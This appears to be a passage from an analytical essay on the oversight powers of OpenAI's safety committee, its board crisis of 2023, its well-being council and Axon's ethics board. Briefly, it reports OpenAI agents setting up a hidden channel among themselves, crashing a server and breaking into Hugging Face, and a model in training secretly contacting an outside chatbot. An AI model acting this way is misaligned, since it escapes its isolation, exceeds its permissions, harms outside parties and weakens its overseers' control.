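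The committee's present powers come from conditions that two state attorneys general set when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it has an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. It can stop the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

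The committee has used these powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, quotes testimony that Kolter gave in May 2026 during Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback. OpenAI has given few details of when or why the committee used its powers, and requests that management accepted show little about whether the committee could impose a delay that management opposed.

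The committee's access to information is less certain. Its chair may attend all meetings of the business's board and receives whatever safety information that board receives. This is useful, but it won't alert the chair to problems that managers don't tell the directors about. OpenAI also promised the committee contact with its safety staff and regular reports on its technical assessments. The nonprofit has a further right to reasonable help from the company's employees and access to its models, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. That right is strong, but using it depends on someone knowing what to ask for.

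Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed why an adviser's reporting line and access to information matter. In May, OpenAI's agents, which the company meant to keep apart, began leaving each other messages on an improvised board inside its systems. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed a server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and several hundred agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

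It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If staff judged them too minor to report, the committee's power to stop a release was irrelevant, especially since the main cause was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

The committee's members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. The committee can halt a launch, but if it has no staff of its own, it has to rely on the people it is supposed to check.

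The committee may soon have other sources. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that the company began in November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols provide for a secure place to work on site and discussions with employees, and they cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If these groups also reported their findings directly to the committee, its members would not have to depend on managers' summaries.

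### Paul Christiano joins the committee

The committee gained a second technical expert on 9 September 2026, when Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the business's board as a non-voting observer. Before then, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the business. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to add a second person who served only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline.

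Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the AI industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He also wrote that his joining OpenAI was "not an endorsement or criticism" of its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

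Christiano in effect offered advice and oversight but declined to provide assurance, a distinction few advisers make so clearly. The public may not make this distinction, and some people will feel reassured simply because he is there. He may also find it harder to correct them over time, since a director owes the organisation confidentiality and he will learn things he can't repeat.

He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he will be judging former colleagues and methods he helped develop. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he now has to stay out of all model evaluations and anything else concerning OpenAI. The government therefore loses some of his help, as often happens when a field has so few experts.

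Neither Christiano's statement nor the Foundation's announcement mentions pay or equity, but the public knows which board he votes on, which committee he sits on, and who can overrule whom. These facts are much more useful for predicting whether an unwelcome opinion will have any effect than Hendrycks's salary, which was almost all the public knew about his job.

### The people who see the tests

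Full-time employees see far more than Christiano can. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, according to VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*. Ellul and Yerramilli's method of comparing salaries would oddly rank the head of preparedness well above the chief executive, since Altman, by his own Senate testimony, was paid only enough for health insurance.

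Management decides first whether to accept in-house safety advisers' recommendations. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI could make this oversight more reliable by sending the committee every recommendation that management rejects, in the group's original wording.

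OpenAI added to these rules on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and the committee oversees them. The first review fills an important gap, because a model that staff use can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, even if no customer sees it.

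Any employee may now propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the advisory group decides if people disagree. This lets junior staff propose publication without relying on their own manager, but company leaders still make the final decision, and they may be embarrassed by what the employee wants to publish.

Part-time directors on a board committee couldn't take part in decisions that have to be made within minutes or hours. On 20 September, for example, an OpenAI model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. The directors could set rules in advance and afterwards review any incidents they were told about.

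Much of this structure is voluntary. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California and EU law, and California can penalise the company for breaking it. But the framework mainly covers models OpenAI has released to outsiders. According to Not For Private Gain, it also leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has become dangerous and whether the safeguards are good enough.

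Anthropic combined more of these functions in one person. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer who, with the chief executive, approved decisions to train or release models. The officer also reviewed major contracts and made sure the work had enough resources. Before Anthropic released a model that needed stronger safeguards, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would see the decision and the evidence behind it. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board promptly about any that posed a material risk. Complaints about the officer went to the board.

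On paper this is an excellent reporting line, with rank, information and a say before the decision. But Anthropic gave the job first to Sam McCandlish and then, in October 2024, to Jared Kaplan, both co-founders. At the company's value ten days after its shares began trading, the seven co-founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their equity implies an average holding of about $13 billion. A Responsible Scaling Officer with that much equity is in almost exactly the opposite position to a one-dollar adviser. He can probably delay a launch, but he could lose a very large amount of money by doing so. Kaplan may well be willing to do that, but outsiders can't infer it from his terms.

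### OpenAI's well-being council

Some advisers neither report to the board nor hold a stake in the company. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers and doctors to advise on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions and mental health. The council would meet regularly with OpenAI's teams, and OpenAI would remain responsible for its own decisions. The announcement doesn't mention any way for the council to reach the board.

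Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, which surprised his staff. OpenAI had said the council would advise on its product decisions, and this was one of them. In January 2026 the company briefed the council on the planned "adult mode". The members unanimously objected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They thought users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get round the age limit. OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

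Their second worry was well founded. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at times mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them could have gained access as adults.

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely, though it still planned to release the feature eventually. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products, but internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. The council may have contributed to the delay by giving more weight to employees' own doubts. But its unanimous objection had not changed the plan in January, and a system that let millions of teenagers through would have been a good reason to wait even without the council.

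The council had more visible success with smaller decisions. OpenAI consulted some of its members on which parental controls to build first, and their comments shaped the wording of the messages that warn parents when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI asked for that advice while it was still deciding what to do. But the chief executive had publicly promised adult mode three months before the briefing, so by then the members could only ask him to go back on it.

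## The OpenAI board crisis: directors with no equity and the power to dismiss

OpenAI's directors had power over Altman, unlike the members of its well-being council, who could only object to his plans. In November 2023 four of the directors dismissed him without needing anyone else's consent, although only one of the four held equity in the company. Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their seats.

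### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled this arm, whose first duty was to the nonprofit's mission and not to investors. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which was 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). They also signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result.

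The board chose its own members, so neither investors nor staff could vote a director out. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to PYMNTS, but had no board seat. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and in November 2023 two of the six did.

| Director | Main job | Equity in OpenAI | Voted to dismiss Altman | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None directly | No | Returned to his job, and to the board in March 2024 |
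| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Yes | No | Returned to his job but not the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | None | Yes | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | None | Yes | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University | None | Yes | Left the board |

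Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* that Sutskever's vested equity was worth about $4 billion during the crisis, based on messages disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Brockman acknowledged in court in 2026 that his shares were by then worth around $30 billion. When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal, it noted that the independent directors held no equity but didn't mention whether they received fees.

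### How the directors came to act

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony in October 2025, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that it had not been feasible earlier and that he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In 2023 three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left for separate reasons, which reduced the board from nine members to six and the votes needed for a majority from five to four.

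This is very close to Warther's model, in which a director who doubts the manager keeps quiet until she expects enough colleagues to join her. Sutskever kept quiet until he had the votes, so his billions don't seem to have determined when he acted.

The independent directors had their own complaints. Toner testified at the trial that she learned about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because the board was used to knowing little (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, The Verge, 2026). Zilis, who was also a director then and is the mother of several of Musk's children, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the lack of notice. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure could resist investor pressure only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice,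 2026).

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

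### From 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Altman later testified that he had warned the directors that a blog post announcing his dismissal would cause chaos, and that they told him it was too late to stop.

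Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to reverse its decision. Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, up from about $29 billion in a sale earlier that year. Ignoring dilution, an employee whose shares were worth $1 million in the spring could expect nearly $3 million if the new sale went ahead.

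The directors talked to Altman about returning but did not agree on terms. On Sunday they replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Hours later Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. Shear thought the board's handling of the dismissal had seriously damaged trust, and he promised to investigate it.

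On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated him and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By 5:10 p.m. New York time, 738 of about 770 employees had signed, WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported. The number reached 747 by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), so only about 23 employees would have remained if everyone who signed had left.

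Sutskever was among the signatories. Three days after voting for the board's actions, he wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in them. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, the three directors with no equity, still refused to give in.

The directors agreed to Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a new board whose other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. The employees' share sale went ahead early in 2024.

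### The law firm's review

The new board formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board, OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the full report.

According to the summary, the directors acted within their broad discretion, and their public statement accurately described their decision and reasons. They dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. But they acted in a hurry, and did not warn the people most affected, make a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. They did not expect to destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

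That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing forces it to. The summary therefore supports the directors' right to act, criticises how they used it, and leaves open whether they judged Altman correctly.

Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Toner and McCauley replied in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) also quotes Altman admitting that he should have shown "more grace and care" in a dispute with a former director.

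The special committee's independence is open to question. Its members, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had to decide whether to endorse the deal that had made them directors. A Delaware judge applying the test from the Oracle case might have seen that as a problem. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt them, and WilmerHale may have done its work impartially. Publishing the whole report would have let outsiders check that work.

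### What the witnesses said under oath

*Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose, went to trial in the spring of 2026, and most of the participants in the board crisis testified under oath. In video testimony, Toner gave no single cause for Altman's dismissal but described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

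Altman denied trying to deceive the board and blamed misunderstandings. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other new directors. That is evidence of Altman's later behavior, but it is weak evidence of how he treated the board in 2023, before Taylor joined it.

Parts of the case against Altman were also weaker than the directors had thought. Sutskever had accused him of misleading Murati about whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that he had known of this only secondhand and didn't know whether the review had taken place. His memo named several people the directors might want to interview, but he hadn't spoken to them himself and didn't know of any director who had. He still thought the overall picture was right.

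The verdict did not resolve any of this. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so neither ruled on the merits of his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Whether having no equity made the directors bolder

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had no money to lose from a fall in OpenAI's value. If each had held 0.1% of the company, their stakes would have been worth $86 million apiece at the price of the coming share sale. A director who thought dismissing Altman had a one-in-five chance of halving the company's value would then have expected to lose $8.6 million by voting for it. Few people could ignore that entirely, especially with buyers waiting.

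Their conduct on the Monday fits this explanation well. The three without equity resisted almost the entire staff, while the only director in the majority with equity changed sides.

But Sutskever was also the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI. The people threatening to leave were his colleagues, and Brockman, whom the board had just removed as chairman, described himself and Sutskever as having been "joined at the hip". In court Sutskever explained that he had put his life into OpenAI and didn't want it destroyed, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He had also testified that he wasn't worried that weekend about losing his equity. He may have underestimated how much the equity influenced him, as people with conflicts of interest often do, but affection for OpenAI would explain his reversal just as well.

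Sutskever's equity didn't stop him from starting the affair. He held equity worth $4 billion when he wrote the memo, and he thought dismissal was the right response to it. By May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and Musk's lawyers wanted to question him as a hostile witness because of it. He still repeated his allegations against the man running the company. He was under oath and so had less choice than an adviser has, but nobody had forced him to write the memo.

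The crisis offers some support for the view that forgoing equity makes an overseer bolder, mainly because the three directors refused to give way at once. The support is limited because only four people were involved, and one differed from the others in both equity and employment, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

The directors' lack of equity also did not rule out other ties. Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, whose founders had invested in Anthropic, and in October 2023 she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic in some respects. Altman and Sutskever discussed removing her from the board over it. On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the directors talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the idea and that he was very unhappy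 about it. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles.

None of this shows that Toner voted against Altman to help Anthropic. Sutskever, who opposed the merger, cast the same vote. But an OpenAI employee who heard about the talks could reasonably have wondered about her loyalties, and knowing that she owned no shares in OpenAI would not have reassured them.

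### Whether it cost them allies

The directors may also have lost because nearly everyone else involved had a financial interest that the directors lacked. Investors wanted to protect their money, and the staff were weeks away from a chance to sell shares at three times the price that spring. Both groups supported Altman.

The timing makes it hard to believe that money played no part, but it can't have been the only motive. The employees wrote that the directors lacked competence and had given no evidence for their allegations. Many of them liked Altman, and some didn't want to see years of work fall apart. Social pressure would also have grown during the day. In the morning, when half the company had signed, an employee could still decline without attracting notice, but by the evening she would have been one of about two dozen who hadn't signed. We can't tell from the signatures how many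 people would have signed if no share sale had been planned.

Microsoft's offer mattered as much as the sale because it made the threat to leave believable. Hundreds of people could leave together and carry on with the same research under the same boss, rather than all giving up their salaries at once and hoping to find work elsewhere.

Giving the directors shares would not have solved this problem. Sutskever had more equity than almost anyone, but it won him no support from the staff, whom he had expected not to feel strongly either way. Directors with shares would have had more in common with the employees, but only because they too would have wanted the sale to go through. They might then have avoided the revolt by never dismissing Altman, but they would have shared the interest they were supposed to be independent of.

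### Whether they simply handled it badly

The most widely supported explanation, shared by people who disagreed about Altman, is that the directors failed to prepare for the dismissal or explain it. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience and complained of poor legal advice. Murati, whose screenshots filled his memo, testified that the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear account of what Altman had failed to be candid about. WilmerHale's findings were similar.

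Murati's position is the most telling because she had serious complaints about Altman and still wanted him back once the company seemed about to collapse. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, found that Murati's own records confused her story in places, so her later account may not capture everything she thought at the time. But she was the directors' main source of evidence and their choice of interim chief executive. If they couldn't keep her support, they had little hope of persuading employees who had never heard the complaints.

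The directors had a reason for secrecy. If they had consulted the staff or Microsoft first, Altman would probably have found out, and he might have persuaded one of the four to change sides. That would have left them with three votes out of six, short of a majority. Not consulting anyone therefore improved their chances of dismissing him, but it also made the dismissal less likely to last.

After the vote, the directors no longer needed secrecy to protect it. They could have published a few examples that didn't identify anyone, or at least shown the evidence to the executives and Microsoft in confidence. They could also have lined up a permanent successor and had a law firm check the memo's claims before relying on them. Nobody can know whether these steps would have been enough. Even good evidence might not have persuaded an employee who stood to make $3 million from the sale.

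Equity therefore mattered, but the equity held by staff and investors mattered most. Because of it, the directors needed to explain their decision more fully than they did in the one sentence they offered.

### Legal power and the ability to use it

The directors brought Altman back themselves, using the same authority they had used to remove him. No court overturned the dismissal, and no shareholder outvoted them. When Musk's lawyer suggested in court that the nonprofit couldn't really dismiss its executives, Altman answered that the board that fired him had also rehired him and appointed its new members.

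Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it helped decide who would sit on it. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* describes text messages from that weekend in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed possible members of a new board. Altman said he had needed reassurance about the board's membership before he would return. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had considered 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, though he called their input suggestions.

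The directors had the legal right to decide who ran OpenAI, but their decision would last only if employees kept working and Microsoft kept supplying money and computers. Both could stop without breaking any rule. Everyone who had signed under the purple box had agreed that the mission came before their stake, but nobody had promised to stay.

Warther's calculation applies here too, with employees in place of fellow directors. If a failed dismissal would do three times as much harm as a successful one would do good, directors should go ahead only if they are more than 75 per cent sure that enough employees will stay. Sutskever and his colleagues apparently thought this was much more likely than it was.

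Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff gave even a director who was willing to see the company close a good reason to negotiate. After Altman's dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if he didn't return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The remark angered the staff, who quoted it in their letter. It is defensible in principle, because a charity meant to make AI safe shouldn't preserve its own business at any cost. But if OpenAI had been destroyed, the same people would have built much the same models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

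The outcome also changed who oversaw the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience their predecessors had. The three who joined in March 2024 had run a foundation, a legal department and a grocery-delivery company. The nonprofit also holds a stake in the business, which OpenAI's lawyer valued at $200 billion during the trial, and this now gives its directors another reason to hesitate before dismissing a successful chief executive.

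### What carries over to an adviser without a vote

An unpaid adviser could still succeed even though directors with full legal power couldn't prevail over a popular chief executive, because the directors were attempting something much harder than most advisers ever will. An adviser who asks for another month of testing doesn't threaten anyone's job, and employees are unlikely to revolt over the request. OpenAI's safety committee has since obtained delays without provoking a crisis, though it has the power to block a release, which an adviser usually lacks.

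The directors' difficulty in getting information applies more directly to an adviser. They were legally responsible for the company and still learned of its most important product from social media. An adviser doesn't have that legal responsibility, so she has even less reason to assume that the company will tell her about a problem. Before she starts, she would do well to get the company's written agreement that she can see test results. Sutskever told the lawyers that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and an adviser would also do well to check a serious allegation with the people involved before she relies on it.

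An adviser also needs allies more than the directors did, because she can't decide anything by herself. The directors had the votes to act first and look for support afterwards, whereas she has to persuade an engineer, a director or the chief executive before anything happens. If she takes token pay and works a few hours a month, she may know few of the staff well enough to do that. Colleagues might see her refusal of equity as a sign of good faith, or as a sign that she has nothing at stake in a decision that could cost them a lot.

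The directors' failure was at least public. Their vote led to an outside investigation, and two and a half years later the main participants were answering questions about it under oath. A company can ignore an adviser's warning without explaining itself to anyone, and outsiders may never learn about the warning unless she tells them.

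## Resigning and speaking out: the Axon ethics board and after

If a company ignores an adviser's warnings, the adviser can resign and tell the public why. Nine members of Axon's ethics board did this in June 2022. Axon makes Taser electric-shock weapons and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. The members left an unusually full record of what the company had promised them, what they advised and why they quit.

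### What Axon promised its board

Axon set up its ethics board in 2018 to advise it on AI products for the police, but gave the board no power to approve or block them. The company chose the first members and also invited civil-liberties and racial-justice advocates, most of whom declined. More than forty advocacy groups wrote to the new board, urging it to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras.

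The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the terms on which the members served. Under the board's operating principles, Axon promised to consult them before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain how its algorithms worked and what data they were trained on. Employees with ethical concerns could go to either of two ombudspeople, one an Axon employee outside the AI team's chain of command and the other a board member. The board could therefore hear about problems that managers hadn't mentioned.

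Members signed a confidentiality agreement. They could not discuss products that Axon was still developing or had abandoned, but they could discuss a product freely once Axon made it public. Some advocates had refused to join the board partly because of this agreement. The members thought it made Axon's staff more open with them.

Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each full meeting, or $15,000 a year with two meetings. Some members refused the money for meetings, some kept it and some gave it to charity, but they had not asked one another and didn't know exactly who did what. Axon also paid $20,000 towards staffing the board to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a member of the board.

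The arrangement took time to work. Axon filled much of the first two meetings with presentations, and members once learned about a product only shortly before they had to discuss it. The members blamed inexperience, and Axon began sending them briefings in advance. By June 2019 it had answered all their requests for information.

That month the board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable to use on body cameras, and that it worked less well on women, young people and people of colour. Axon agreed not to develop face-matching products, given the state of the technology, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*. This was a success for the board, but Axon gave up little, since it had told the members that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product.

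### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. The members spent more than a year on the idea and decided to consider only a small trial, in which police would use the drone in situations where an officer who approached an armed person might otherwise shoot. They also drew up strict safeguards, such as requiring a supervisor's approval before the Taser could fire and local legislators' authorisation for the trial.

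In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even this limited trial. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by the former members, explains both positions. American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and the four who voted in favour thought the drone might save many of them. The eight who voted against took that possibility seriously but doubted that the safeguards would hold. Many police forces don't enforce their own rules on the use of force, and a successful trial would lead to sales to far less careful forces. Research on ordinary Tasers also gave them some reason for concern, since Chicago officers who received Tasers used force 10 per cent more often overall, with no drop in their use of firearms.

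On 24 May a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other public places, together with surveillance cameras. The board had never evaluated this use. Axon told the members shortly before the announcement, and they objected strongly. Friedman said he had "begged" Rick Smith, the chief executive, not to go public without consulting them, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

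Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". They had always known that Axon could reject their advice, as it had before. This time, it announced a much more ambitious plan without asking them, only weeks after they had opposed a modest one.

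Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned must have voted for it. That member presumably left because of the broken promise or the plan for schools, rather than because they thought Taser drones were always unacceptable. So an adviser can lose confidence in a company even when she agrees with much of what it wants to do.

Smith announced a pause in the project the same day. He said that he had meant to start a public conversation and that he regretted the members had left before Axon could answer their technical questions, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The Policing Project, which Axon had paid, also stopped staffing the board.

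Nobody has published which members took Axon's fees, and the membership had changed since 2019, so we can't compare those who accepted fees with those who refused them. We know only that three-quarters of the members resigned together even though Axon had offered all of them fees. Unpaid members might have left sooner or objected more strongly to earlier decisions, but the case gives no evidence either way.

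### What the resignations achieved

Axon also gave up relatively little by pausing. Friedman pointed out at the time that the company was a couple of years away from having a product, so it had no sales to lose.

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to advise it on a limited number of products each year. The company called the council independent, although an Axon executive vice president led it. A year later The Markup could find no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. Axon also seemed to have removed the old board's reports from its website.

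Meanwhile, Axon remained interested in armed drones. In April 2023 it announced that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. That September it had no Taser drone for sale and said the idea was still at an early stage.

Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, the Associated Press reported. Axon called this early research, not a product launch. Its 2019 promise had always depended on the state of the technology, which had since improved, but the board that obtained the promise no longer existed to judge whether the improvement was enough.

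The members had therefore delayed one product and drawn public attention to it, but Axon's later oversight was weaker and less open than theirs. They might have prevented this by staying, though Axon had just shown that it would ignore them on an important decision, and staying would have meant lending their names to a promise the company no longer kept.

### What gives a resignation force

The Axon members had several advantages that a lone adviser may lack, including that nine people resigning together were much harder to dismiss than one. If a single member leaves a board of twelve, the company can thank her and appoint somebody else, but Axon could hardly claim to have a working ethics board with three members left.

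The ethics board members who resigned also gave a specific reason that outsiders could check. Anyone could compare Axon's written promise with its announcement and see that the company had not consulted the board properly. An adviser who resigns because she no longer trusts a founder may be just as justified, but the founder can blame a personality clash.

Axon also needed a good reputation because it sells mainly to police forces, which spend public money and often answer to elected councils. A company whose customers don't care about its ethics has less to fear from a resignation. The founder's attitude also matters, because a founder who controls the company can decide to put up with bad publicity.

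The members could discuss the school drones only because Axon had made the mistake of announcing them publicly, so the confidentiality agreement no longer prevented it. If Axon had continued the project quietly, members could have resigned but could not have explained why. OpenAI's former exit agreements, which put vested equity at risk, would have been an even stronger deterrent to speaking out.

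Studies suggest that company directors who leave over a problem often don't say so. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, examined companies whose independent directors had left unexpectedly. These companies went on to perform worse, and were more likely to have to correct their accounts or face shareholder lawsuits. Their share prices also fell when the departures became public.

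Losing a good director might itself have caused these problems. To test this, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at companies where a director had died, since those directors had not chosen to leave. The results better fit the idea that the directors who resigned had seen trouble coming. In the title of an earlier version of the paper, the researchers asked whether outside directors "quit when they are most needed".

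An invented example shows how much a departure can reveal. Suppose one company in ten is heading for serious trouble, and a director leaves unexpectedly each year at 20 per cent of those companies but at only 5 per cent of the others. When a director leaves unexpectedly, an investor who knows nothing else about the company should raise its chance of being in trouble from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. The investor still doesn't know what the trouble might be, and more than two-thirds of such departures happen at sound companies.

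A stated reason for resigning would help, but it may not be the true one. In *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing But the Truth When They Resign?*, Bar-Hava and colleagues (2021) studied directors' explanations and concluded that bland ones, such as being too busy, may hide concerns about the company. Directors have good reasons to be discreet. They may want seats on other boards, and chief executives would rather not appoint someone who publicly attacks former colleagues.

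American securities rules make it harder for a director of a listed company to leave in complete silence. The company must report her resignation within four business days. If it knows that she left because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, it must also describe the disagreement and publish any letter she wrote about it. These rules don't apply to an adviser who is not a director, so a company may simply remove her name from its website, and outsiders then don't get even the vague warning that a director's resignation can give.

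An adviser who takes no pay or equity has none to lose by resigning, and a company has more reason to take her objections seriously if it believes she might leave. But she may leave too early, or leave quietly to protect her reputation, when a paid adviser would have stayed and argued.

### The departures of 2026

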